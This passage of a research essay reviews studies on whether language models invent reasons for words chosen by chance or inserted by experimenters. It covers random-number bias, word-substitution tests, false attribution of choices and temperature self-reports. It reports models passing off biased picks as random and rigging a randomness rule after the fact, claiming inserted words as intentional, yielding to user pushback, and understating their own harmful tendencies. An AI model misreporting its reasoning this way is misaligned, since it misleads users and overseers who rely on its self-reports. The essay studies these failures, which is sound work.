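A model can play the game properly if it writes its choice down. Shanahan and colleagues suggested writing it in a note that the user can't see, or in code in the visible conversation. Models that reason at length before replying could do this, but reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. In the number game, the reasoning versions of Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-v3.1 changed targets more often than the ordinary versions did. A note helps only if it names an option and stays in the context on later turns.

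Luo and colleagues instead fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its later probabilities close to those from the first probe, and the drift rate fell from 37% to 14%. This makes the model's account more consistent but not true, because the model still hasn't made a choice before the first probe that it could report. Consistent answers would also give users even less reason to doubt the account.

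### False answers from a sampler and a coin

Shkolnikov's second experiment, with the equipment log, used questions that had a right answer. In states where the sampler could still pick the false answer, including some where the model favoured the true one, about one sampled reply in five was false. If that rate was similar in both models, roughly 5% of Gemma's replies and 1% of Qwen's would be false across all states.

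Shkolnikov took the model out of the selection altogether by having an outside program pick "Yes" or "No" at random, with equal odds. The program returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the true answer in most of the states tested. The program had no access to the log and no motive to mislead anyone, but a reader who saw only the transcript would see an assistant giving a false report and might well look for a motive.

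A model asked "why did you say no?" would be in much the same position as that reader, because the text contains the same word whether its own sampler or the coin determined it. Shkolnikov studied deception and did not ask for explanations of these false answers.

Asking a model to explain a false answer could test the theory better than the guessing game does, because the log contradicts the false answer, whereas any option in the game is acceptable. A model that favoured the truth should apologize for the false answer and justify its pick in the game. If a model confidently justified both, that would suggest that it defends any answer attributed to it, which would fit the persona explanation.

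### What models volunteer about random picks

An experimenter could ask a model for a random number and then ask "why that one?" to learn how it describes a chance pick in its own words. But the number is often much less random than it looks. Ukrainska Pravda's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42* reported an informal test in which ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 all gave 27 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 50.

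Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured this by computing the probability of each possible number instead of counting samples. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained version was further from an even spread. When Google's Gemma 3 4B was asked for a number from 1 to 30, making every number equally likely would have required moving 13.5% of the probability in the base model and 96.6% in the post-trained one. When Ansari started the post-trained model's reply with "Answer:", it gave 17 a probability that rounds to 100%.

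For that model, chance had almost nothing to do with 17, so "I chose it" would be partly true. People also have favourites. Ansari cites work by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit said 7. The psychologists argued that people deliberately look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, so "It felt random" may be a person's real reason for saying 7. Whether anything similar happens in a model is unknown, and Ansari did not ask the models for explanations. A study that did ask without first checking the probabilities would mix explanations of habitual answers with explanations of accidental ones.

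In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times in total and told them to add no other text. Some added notes anyway. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote in one reply that it "can't actually generate random numbers", and in another that its number "is randomly generated and will differ each time". None of the notes listed in the paper gives a personal reason for the number.

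DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, came closer to describing its choices as intentional. In about 60% of calls it wrote that it was overcomplicating the task and then just picked a number, often citing famous ones such as 42 or 73. In about 30% the reasoning included the idea of using personal details, such as its birthday or phone number. Occasionally it suggested choosing by "how I'm feeling right now", with a high number for an energetic mood. The model has no birthday or phone number, so these details, like Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud, most likely come from human writing.

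This reasoning came before the answer, so unlike a later explanation, it could have influenced the number. But Coronado-Blázquez found that the final output often differed from the number the reasoning had apparently settled on. In those cases, the model gave reasons for a number it did not output.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found models making the opposite error, presenting non-random choices as random. They had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they presented two activities and asked the model to pick one "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Most of the other models also favoured the activities they had rated highly, yet their replies mostly presented the picks as random, sometimes even when a summary of the model's reasoning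 showed it deliberately choosing its favourite. Betley and colleagues could not rule out that the ratings partly reflect what the model expects to be good for the friends.

The models described a random draw as a choice in Shkolnikov's game, where the prompt said "choose", and a biased choice as random in this study, where the prompt said "random". In both, the account matched the request better than it matched the process. This could happen because the model continues text plausibly or because the assistant persona wants to appear to have followed instructions, and the contrast doesn't show which. The results do count against the strongest version of the missing-concept explanation, because these models readily mention randomness and some warned that a language model cannot be truly random. They might still fail to apply the idea to an ordinary word that nobody asked them to pick at random.

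Betley and colleagues then gave the models a real source of randomness, a tool that returns the current time to a millionth of a second. A model could fix a rule in advance, such as "even means option 1", and follow it. Instead, models often called the tool first and made up the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it used the rule that an even number meant the mountain, but switched to a different rule when that one would have sent the friends to the nightclub. GPT-5.5's correlation was still 0.53 with the clock. It fell to 0.14 with a tool that returned only heads or tails, which leaves less room for choosing a rule afterwards.

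## Experiments in which someone else changed the words

In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models almost always stuck with the option the sampler had drawn, and any of the ten options would have been acceptable. An experimenter can also replace a word the model favoured with one it gave almost no probability. If the model then says it meant the new word, the claim is plainly false.

### A new word for every "the"

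Cetoli's Sleight of Word benchmark, the source of the "scarf" and "rowboat" replies, does this on a large scale. It combines 100 short factual questions, such as "what is the capital of Australia?", with 101 substitutes for the word "the". One hundred of the substitutes are names of everyday objects, and the last is "Mandela effect", a popular term for a false memory that many people share. Each of the 19 models was tested on all 10,100 combinations. The models had between about 2 and 72 billion parameters. All had been through post-training and were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

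The models used greedy decoding, so random draws played no part. Whenever a model produced "the" as a whole word, the test program replaced it before the model computed the next token. The model then had to continue from a text that contained "canoe", say, with nothing to show that it had produced "the". Three other language models read each answer and voted on four questions:

- whether the answer remarked that a word was out of place;
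- whether it still answered the question correctly;
- whether it derailed, by becoming incoherent or repetitive or by fixating on the odd word;
- whether it stated that one word had replaced another.

Derailment was the most common reaction, occurring in 62% to 97% of answers depending on the model. The share of answers that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of answers stated that a word had been replaced, and the highest rate for any one model was 1.3%.

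The method itself accounts for some of this. An answer with six nonsense words in it is already close to incoherent, whatever the model does next. The program also kept replacing "the" while the model was commenting on the problem. One Qwen model got as far as writing "Lantern is replaced with lantern", which suggests that it was trying to name the original word and the program swapped that too. (The program did spare "the" directly after a quotation mark, so a model could still name the word by quoting it.)

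The phrase "Mandela effect" was meant to hint that something was wrong with the model's record of its own words. It raised the share of answers that remarked on the oddity from 16% to 22%, but raised derailment more, from 78% to 89%. In Qwen2.5-72B, the phrase lowered the share of answers that remarked on the oddity from 45% to 10%.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave a token before producing it. Less expected tokens have higher surprisal. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an undisturbed answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means that the typical probability of a token fell by about 42%.

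Cetoli concludes that every model registers the swap internally, even when its reply doesn't mention it. The higher surprisal does show that the odd word disturbed the model's predictions, but the same word would probably have done so in a text by somebody else, and Cetoli did not test this. Higher surprisal is therefore weak evidence that a model detected interference with its own writing.

The models with the largest increases in surprisal were not the ones that commented most often on the odd word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase and commented in 13% of answers. Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest and commented in 3%. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, with a modest increase of 0.18. Model family predicted the comment rate better than size or training in reasoning did: the three Qwen2.5 models commented in 33% to 46% of answers, while the newer Qwen3 32B did so in 11%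 and Qwen3.6 27B in 5%. Something in their training presumably explains the difference, but these are finished assistants that differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage is responsible.

### A joke, a slip and a user's typo

When a model did try to explain the odd word, it usually gave a false cause. Cetoli treats both Gemma's "I was trying to be playful" and Qwen's apology for "rowboat", which begins "I meant to say", as invented agency. But only Gemma described the word as a deliberate choice, since Qwen's apology presents it as a slip.

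When asked how many letters the English alphabet has, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that there are 26 letters in "doormat", called the word a probable typo, and told the user, "you likely meant 'English alphabet'". The program had swapped the word while the model was repeating the wording of the question, which may have made it easier to blame the user. After Gemma 4 31B's answer about Australia turned into "Canoeberra", the model continued, "Wait, I mean Canberra", and gave no reason.

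The paper gives examples of invented agency but no rate for it. None of its four labels records the cause an answer gave for the odd word, so answers that call the word a joke, apologize for it or blame the user's typing all count as remarks on it. The rate of remarks is a rough upper limit on the rate of invented agency, because an answer that explains the word as a joke must also mention it. For Gemma 3 27B, the model that claimed to be playful, the limit is about 13% of answers. Cetoli has published the code, so others could measure the actual rate by adding a label for the stated cause.

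Intentional framing is also hard to find with this benchmark because the inserted words are hard to justify. The questions have one right answer, and a noun such as "scarf" is ungrammatical where "the" should be. If models infer intentions from words as the theory suggests, most of their explanations here should be apologies. To test whether models justify inserted words, an experimenter needs to replace one reasonable choice with another.

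### Choice blindness in people

Psychologists had already tried this on people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, except in three of the 15 rounds, when the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other one. In some rounds, the experimenter also asked why they had chosen it.

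Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards are included. Johansson and colleagues called this failure "choice blindness". Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap if someone tried it on them.

Participants explained why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotionally engaged as those people gave for their real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features cannot have been why the participant chose the original. Others fitted only the original face, so those participants still had some access to their real choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled.

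Later work suggests that "blindness" may be too strong a word. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap without saying so. Some people who invented reasons may therefore have suspected something and gone along with the experimenter, which would be politeness more than confabulation. The same doubt applies to language models, since developers train them to be agreeable.

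### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the idea to the comparisons of AI answers that developers use in preference training. In the first experiment, 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In 200 of the trials, Wu swapped in the rejected answer before the explanation, and participants objected to only 9% of these swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

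Wu then tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 200 pairs of answers, picked one from each pair and explained why, at temperature zero. The next user message attributed the opposite choice to the model. If the model had picked B, for example, the user wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and then asked what made that response the stronger one.

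Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. These rates are far lower than the 91% for people, but the comparison is unfair because a model's first reply, with its choice and reasons, was still in the conversation, whereas the people could see only the swapped answer.

Wu shortened the note. In another version, the model's first reply gave only the label of the chosen response, with no reasons. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false attribution significantly more often, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six models detected nearly every false attribution in both versions. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the user's claim with their earlier text rather than by monitoring their own choices.

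That conclusion is reasonable, although the label alone was enough to show that the user's claim was false. DeepSeek-R1 only had to compare two letters, and in half the cases it either didn't compare them or did and agreed with the user anyway. Written reasons may have helped mainly by making it harder to agree, since the model would have had to contradict a whole paragraph of its own.

In another condition, the user named the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Wu reports this condition for 13 models, whose median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of the models that had corrected a false record of their choice abandoned their choice when a user disagreed with it.

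It is less clear how often the models invented reasons. Wu classified their replies as detecting the error, accepting it or ambiguous, but did not analyse the reasons they gave, as the experiment with people had done. The paper describes one case, from a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 false attributions. In the one it accepted, the model had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it replied that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant".

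The second set of reasons supports the opposite choice, so it cannot explain the first one. But the user had asked what made Response A stronger, and a model can answer that without claiming to remember a decision. The reply would clearly describe the choice as deliberate only if it were about the choice itself, as in "I picked A because it was more focused".

Wu also found that models accepted the false attribution more often when their original preference was "weak", meaning that human raters had favoured the other response. This loosely supports the theory's prediction that people and models justify an inserted choice most readily when either option would have been plausible. The support is only loose because a model can disagree with human raters and still give its own choice a probability of 99%.

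### Its own answer or another model's

If the assistant persona makes a model defend its own words, the model should defend the same words less when they come from someone else. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed that answer again or replaced it with "xx", gave advice attributed to another language model, and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser and varied its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and whether its advice agreed with the model's answer, disagreed or was neutral.

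Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible to it and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the adviser said nothing.

The last result matters for accidental outputs and near-ties because the researchers set the temperature to 1, so chance could have determined some of the first answers. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it sometimes picked the other latitude the second time, even with no advice. When it could see the answer, it kept that answer every time, including any that had been only slightly more or less likely than the alternative.

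Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident in it, by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. We would expect this from the self-delusion argument of Ortega and colleagues, in which the model treats its own output as evidence, as if it came from someone who knew. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar, that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it.

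The researchers also checked whether Gemma was merely copying. They gave it an easier task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. So it was reading the question again and usually rejected the plainly false answers, though it kept about a quarter of them.

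In the most relevant experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size instead of to Gemma. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a drive towards self-consistency rather than a tendency to stay close to any answer already given.

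However, the new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt included no such statement about Gemma. The experiment therefore changed both the source and the information about its reliability, and a careful reader gives less weight to any source of unknown reliability.

Gemma didn't generally ignore other models' answers, either. In the main experiment, it gave opposing advice more than twice the weight that probability theory would justify. When it couldn't see its own answer and the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma still switched in most cases unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Another model's answer had a large effect when the prompt called it advice and almost none when the prompt called it the original answer. The wording may therefore explain part of what looks like Gemma's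 loyalty to itself.

A better test would state the same accuracy for both speakers. It would also ask the model for its reasons, because a model can keep an answer without claiming to have meant it. The basic effect of a model seeing its own answer also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but the comparison with another model's answer comes from Gemma 3 12B, which is small by current standards.

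### How much a consistent self explains

Even with these problems, the Gemma result is the best evidence in this group for the persona explanation. But a character can be consistent by standing by what it has just said or by keeping the same tastes and values over time. The two normally go together, but they conflict when someone inserts an uncharacteristic opinion into what the character has said.

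Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for everyday preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference. One answer began with inserted praise for blockbusters, and the model continued, "if I'm being honest about my own perspective", before choosing independent games.

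A model that returns to its usual view after someone inserts a different one into its output has stable preferences and doesn't justify the inserted words, but it often fails to recognise them as inserted. Wang and colleagues found that Claude frequently returned to its usual view while still identifying the inserted text as its own when asked. Models told only to continue a conversation hardly ever mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier turn. However, Claude models usually disown a single random word forced into their answer if someone asks about it.

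The persona explanation therefore needs an account of which kind of consistency post-training rewards. If it rewards standing by one's words, the assistant should defend an inserted opinion. If it rewards stable traits, the assistant should defend an insertion that suits its character and retract one that doesn't. This second prediction is hard to tell apart from the theory's prediction that a model will apologize for a word that clashes with the context and justify one that fits.

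Another of their results may reflect self-flattery. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim authorship of a coding session when it had succeeded than when it had failed. A persona trained to seem competent might do that, but so might a model that infers that good work is more likely to be its own, which is a fair guess for a strong coding model.

The missing-concept explanation gets some support from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues warned models beforehand that someone might have inserted text. The models then recognised more of the insertions and resisted them more often, but they also disowned more text that they had written. The warning made them more likely to attribute any text to outside interference, so only part of the improvement came from better distinguishing inserted text from their own.

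### The training-text reply

In the simplest version of the training-text explanation, a model invents reasons for any speaker as readily as for itself. The Gemma result doesn't fit that version, if the result holds up under a better control. A defender of the explanation could reply that human text is also biased, because people stand by what they have said and are quicker to doubt a stranger. Kumaran and colleagues point out that people, too, favour a choice only when they believe it was theirs. A model that continues the text of a speaker who has just answered "b" should therefore stick to "b", and it has less reason to do so when "b" was someone else's answer. This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because human text would then account for a model treating its own answers and other people's either equally or unequally.

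Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives more direct evidence that such a gap can come from examples, without a motive. Tsui placed the same error, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the two success rates. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Across three sets of problems, the average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

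Tsui traced this blind spot, which can look like an unwillingness to admit mistakes, to the examples used in fine-tuning. In several widely used collections, more than half of the answers contained no word that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no extra training, reduced it by 89.3% on average across the models.

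Adding the single word "Wait" made a large difference, which makes sense if the models were continuing the text in the most likely way. Replies usually end after a confident answer, and second thoughts usually follow "Wait". If the models had been trying to appear competent, one word should not have changed so much. Similarly, a model may justify an odd word because its training examples contain many justifications and few retractions.

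But Tsui's result doesn't clearly favour pretraining text over the persona, because the examples came from post-training. Tsui suggests that human demonstrators and raters prefer polished answers without visible mistakes, and a developer who wanted a self-assured character would choose similar examples. The two conditions also differed in more than authorship, since an error in the user's message came before a new reply, while an error in the model's own turn came in the middle of one. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the role of the text in the conversation.

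## Asking models about their own sampling

When Gemma called "scarf" playful and Qwen apologised for "rowboat", neither raised the possibility that no speaker had picked the word. According to the missing-concept explanation they couldn't have, because they had never learned about sampling. The explanation combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- the model has no idea of sampling;
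- the model knows that language models sample, but doesn't apply this to its own words;
- the model accepts that a sampler picks its words, but can't tell which of them owed much to chance.

A model that lacks the concept of sampling should be unable to explain how any language model picks a word. If it explains this correctly but then gives a personal reason for its own choice between almost equally probable words, it has the concept and isn't applying it to itself. Testing whether it can tell its chance picks from its other picks is harder, because the experimenter needs words whose probabilities were recorded.

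In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that a Qwen model gave "apple" a probability of 97% when told "Name a word", but only 2.4% when told "Pick a random word". If the model says "apple" and the user asks why, "It was a random draw" is a poor answer after the first request and a good one after the second. A model that gives this answer both times has the concept of sampling but applies it without regard to how likely the word was.

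### Gemini and its temperature

The temperature test by Comșa and Shanahan mostly tests whether a model applies the concept of temperature to itself. In the denial they print as typical, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote that it did not use a temperature "like traditional language models do", so it associated temperature with language models. When they asked directly whether it was a large language model, it answered yes. Together, those two statements imply that Gemini had a temperature, but it didn't draw that conclusion.

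The assistant persona could also explain the denial. The same reply then described the model as having "a comprehensive understanding of language" and mentioned Google's continual updates, which sounds like a product description. A character trained to present itself as more advanced than older systems might deny having their settings.

Comșa and Shanahan next reminded Gemini that it was a language model with a temperature setting, and asked whether that setting was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, Gemini described what text looks like at each extreme and correctly estimated that its own setting was "relatively low". It cited its "recent responses" as evidence, although the only response in the conversation was the one it was writing. At 1.5, Gemini answered the same prompt with another denial and gave no estimate.

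Gemini did better when it could judge its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count these as minimal cases of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the correct report. They chose the examples to clarify a concept and give no success rate, but they note that the model was sometimes wrong.

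### Crazy sentences at low settings

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues want to reserve "introspection" for a process by which a system learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

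They also doubted that the models were judging their own sampling temperature correctly. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional animals than for elephants.

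These models correctly associated high temperatures with strange text, but they didn't account for the request. When a user asks for a crazy sentence, strange words become probable, so a model will write them even at a very low temperature. To infer the temperature, a model has to compare the words with the probabilities it assigned them given the request.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues had each model judge sentences written by itself and by the other three, using only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models did no better on their own sentences than on those of others. A judge that answers "HIGH" to every crazy sentence and "LOW" to every factual one is right half the time, because half the temperatures were high and half were low. Two thirds of the prompts asked for one of those two kinds of sentence,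 so the bias found in the first experiment would account for much of the poor score. When every judge is at chance, comparing them can't reveal much about whether models have privileged access to their own temperature.

When a model explains an odd word, it matters little which definition of introspection is right. A model that could detect chance in its own text only as well as an outsider could would still be able to answer "why did you say that?" honestly, but these models couldn't detect it even that well.

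### The temperature is in the text

A program can often recover the temperature from the same kind of evidence. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, used the scores that a network gives to every possible token at each step. The best estimate is the value of T at which

Σ z(observed) = Σ E[z | T]

where the left side adds up the scores of the tokens that appeared, and the right side adds up the average scores that sampling at temperature T would produce. With the three-token vocabulary used earlier, whose scores were 2.0, 1.8 and 0, the expected score per step is about 1.90 at T = 0.5 and 1.67 at T = 1.5. If the tokens in a long text average 1.67, the higher setting is the better guess.

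Mikhaylovskiy generated ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperature settings with a range of small and medium-sized models. For most of the models, the estimated temperature was close to the true one, except at the low and high ends. Very low temperatures can't be told apart because they yield the same text. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families could also estimate the temperature of each other's texts reasonably well, and did better within their own family. So estimating the temperature doesn't require the scores of the model that wrote the text, though they help.

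Two hundred tokens provide much more evidence than one sentence about elephants. In the three-token example, the average score over ten steps at T = 1.5 typically differs from 1.67 by about 0.20, almost the whole gap between the two settings. High temperatures are easier to spot with a real vocabulary because they let in bizarre words, but a model judging a single ordinary sentence may have too little evidence. Genre also affects the result. Mikhaylovskiy applied the method to human writing, which has no sampling temperature, and got 1.10 for a collection of jokes and 0.92 for Python code.

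Even a model that estimated its temperature perfectly could not tell from that alone which words were accidents. The temperature is one number for the whole answer, but the role of chance varies from word to word. To explain a particular word honestly, the model would need the probabilities at that step. The extra surprise that Cetoli measured suggests that the model has some of this information, at least for odd words.

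### Newer models and the word "random"

Unlike Gemini Pro 1.0, the newer models that Betley and colleagues asked for random picks clearly had some idea of chance and could apply it to themselves. Some of them warned that a language model can't be truly random. This warning fairly describes a network with lopsided probabilities, such as the small Gemma model that almost always gave 17, but it is not about sampling. A model could give it whenever a user asks for a random number and still say that it wrote "coast" because it loves the sea.

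Betley and colleagues consider why models deny a bias that shows in their choices. A model may intend to be fair and be unable to observe that it is failing, or training may have penalised admissions of bias. They find the first explanation less plausible in the activity test, because the model's reasoning often contradicts its reply. A missing concept can't explain that contradiction either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test at their maximum reasoning setting. Their accounts were therefore closer to the truth, but mainly because their behaviour had changed to match what they said.

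### A theory of assistants in general

If a model has no special knowledge of its own words, it should describe itself much as it would describe any other AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for behaviour in general. They measured how models acted in nine sets of tests, for example how often the models abandoned a correct answer on a given school subject when a user pushed back. Then they asked the models to predict those rates.

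When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the correlation was higher, at 0.28, when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. It was higher still, at 0.35, for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at knowing which tendencies were their own.

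This fits the missing-concept explanation, which predicts that a model will treat its own words and another AI's alike. But the models consistently reported less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than about a generic agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect that kind of flattery from the assistant persona, but not from ignorance alone. The study concerned predictions about conduct, though, and a model might have more information about a word it has just written than about how it would act later.

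Other studies found more evidence of self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies without special training, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. The overview calls the overall evidence mixed.

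Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that a model can pass such tests by matching patterns in surface cues. Wang and colleagues give an example. When they asked a model directly whether some altered text was its own, it pointed to missing spaces after the punctuation and said it generally used proper spacing. This was a sensible way to spot tampering, but a proofreader could have used it too, and it would not help with a word the sampler drew in the ordinary way.

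### A correction or a new script

A user could supply the missing concept by explaining that a random draw picks each word, and then ask the model why it said "coast". If the reply now mentions chance, the model may have understood something about itself. But the training-text explanation predicts the same reply, because a conversation about sampling is likely to continue with more talk of sampling. A model that answers every such question with "it was a random draw" is still giving a stock answer.

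Bayes' rule helps to separate these possibilities. Telling a model about sampling raises the prior probability of an accident, but it provides no evidence about any particular word. Suppose that an odd word is 20 times as likely to appear by accident as on purpose, and that an ordinary word is only a fifth as likely. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that each word was an accident is then:

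| Prior probability of an accident | Odd word | Ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 64% |

If a model names the most likely cause and starts with a 1% prior that a word was an accident, it will claim to have meant both words. At 50% it gets both right, although it has learned nothing new about either. At 90% it calls both accidents. The same information can therefore make a model's account more or less accurate, depending on how far it moves the prior. To tell which has happened, an experimenter has to count both the accidents the model correctly identifies and the intended words it wrongly calls accidents.

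In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a model about a different kind of hidden event. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening turn of a conversation, they added a pattern representing a concept, such as love or bread, to its internal state. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document explaining how earlier internal states remain available to later steps, and a summary of research in which Claude models had detected injections. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

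This looks like a correction, since "yes" became much more likely mainly when it was true. But the explanation didn't have to be accurate. In another version, the prompt falsely told the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. With the same document, accuracy was then 84%, compared with 70% when the description was true. (Accuracy here is the average of the scores with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) Accuracy also reached 84% with a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", when the question followed a page of meaningless filler text. With the more specific descriptions, filler and a cheerful text about gardening helped much less than the document did. So the document's content mattered, but the model doesn't seem to have used it to work out what was happening in its own processing.

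The document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model said "yes" with a probability of 97% when nothing had happened. These figures imply a lower probability of "yes", about 73%, after a real injection. A higher prior can't explain this, because it would never make an accident seem less likely when there is evidence for one than when there is none. The document seems to have given this model an answer to repeat rather than a better way of checking. Qwen2.5-72B, the third model tested, reached 88.6% accuracy with the document, so the effect of the same text depended heavily on the model.

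Sampling may be harder for a model to detect than injection, because an injected pattern disturbs the network's internal state. When the sampler picks between words with nearly equal probabilities, the only trace of that choice is the word itself.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers tell a model that the sampler drew a particular word and then ask the model why it said that word. The closest experiments each did only part of this. Shkolnikov asked models for reasons after a random draw, but had told them to choose. Wang and colleagues warned models about inserted text, and the models then also disowned more of their own writing, much as Llama did with injections. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that an answer came from another model, which changed how Gemma treated the answer, but did not ask for an explanation.

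Training might succeed where a note in the prompt fails, but the one relevant result isn't encouraging. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour. This could improve the model's predictions about that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

In a direct test, researchers could record the probability of each word, then tell the model either that chance had settled a word or that the word had been almost certain, and make half of these statements false. A model that is following a script will accept whatever it is told, while one that can consult its own probabilities should object if told that chance had settled "apple", which had a probability of 97%. In a separate condition, the researchers could explain sampling in general without mentioning the word in question. If the model then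 stopped inventing reasons for near-ties, where the top words were about equally likely, but still gave reasons for near-certain words, the obstacle would have been that it lacked the idea of sampling or failed to apply it. If it explained sampling correctly but still said that it had meant the near-tie, the cause would have to be an inability to recognise near-ties, the training text or the persona.

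## Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

A model that can explain sampling may still describe a randomly sampled word as deliberate, because the character it plays would do so. If this habit comes from post-training, as in the persona explanation, post-trained models should describe such words as deliberate more often than their base models do.

### One character out of many

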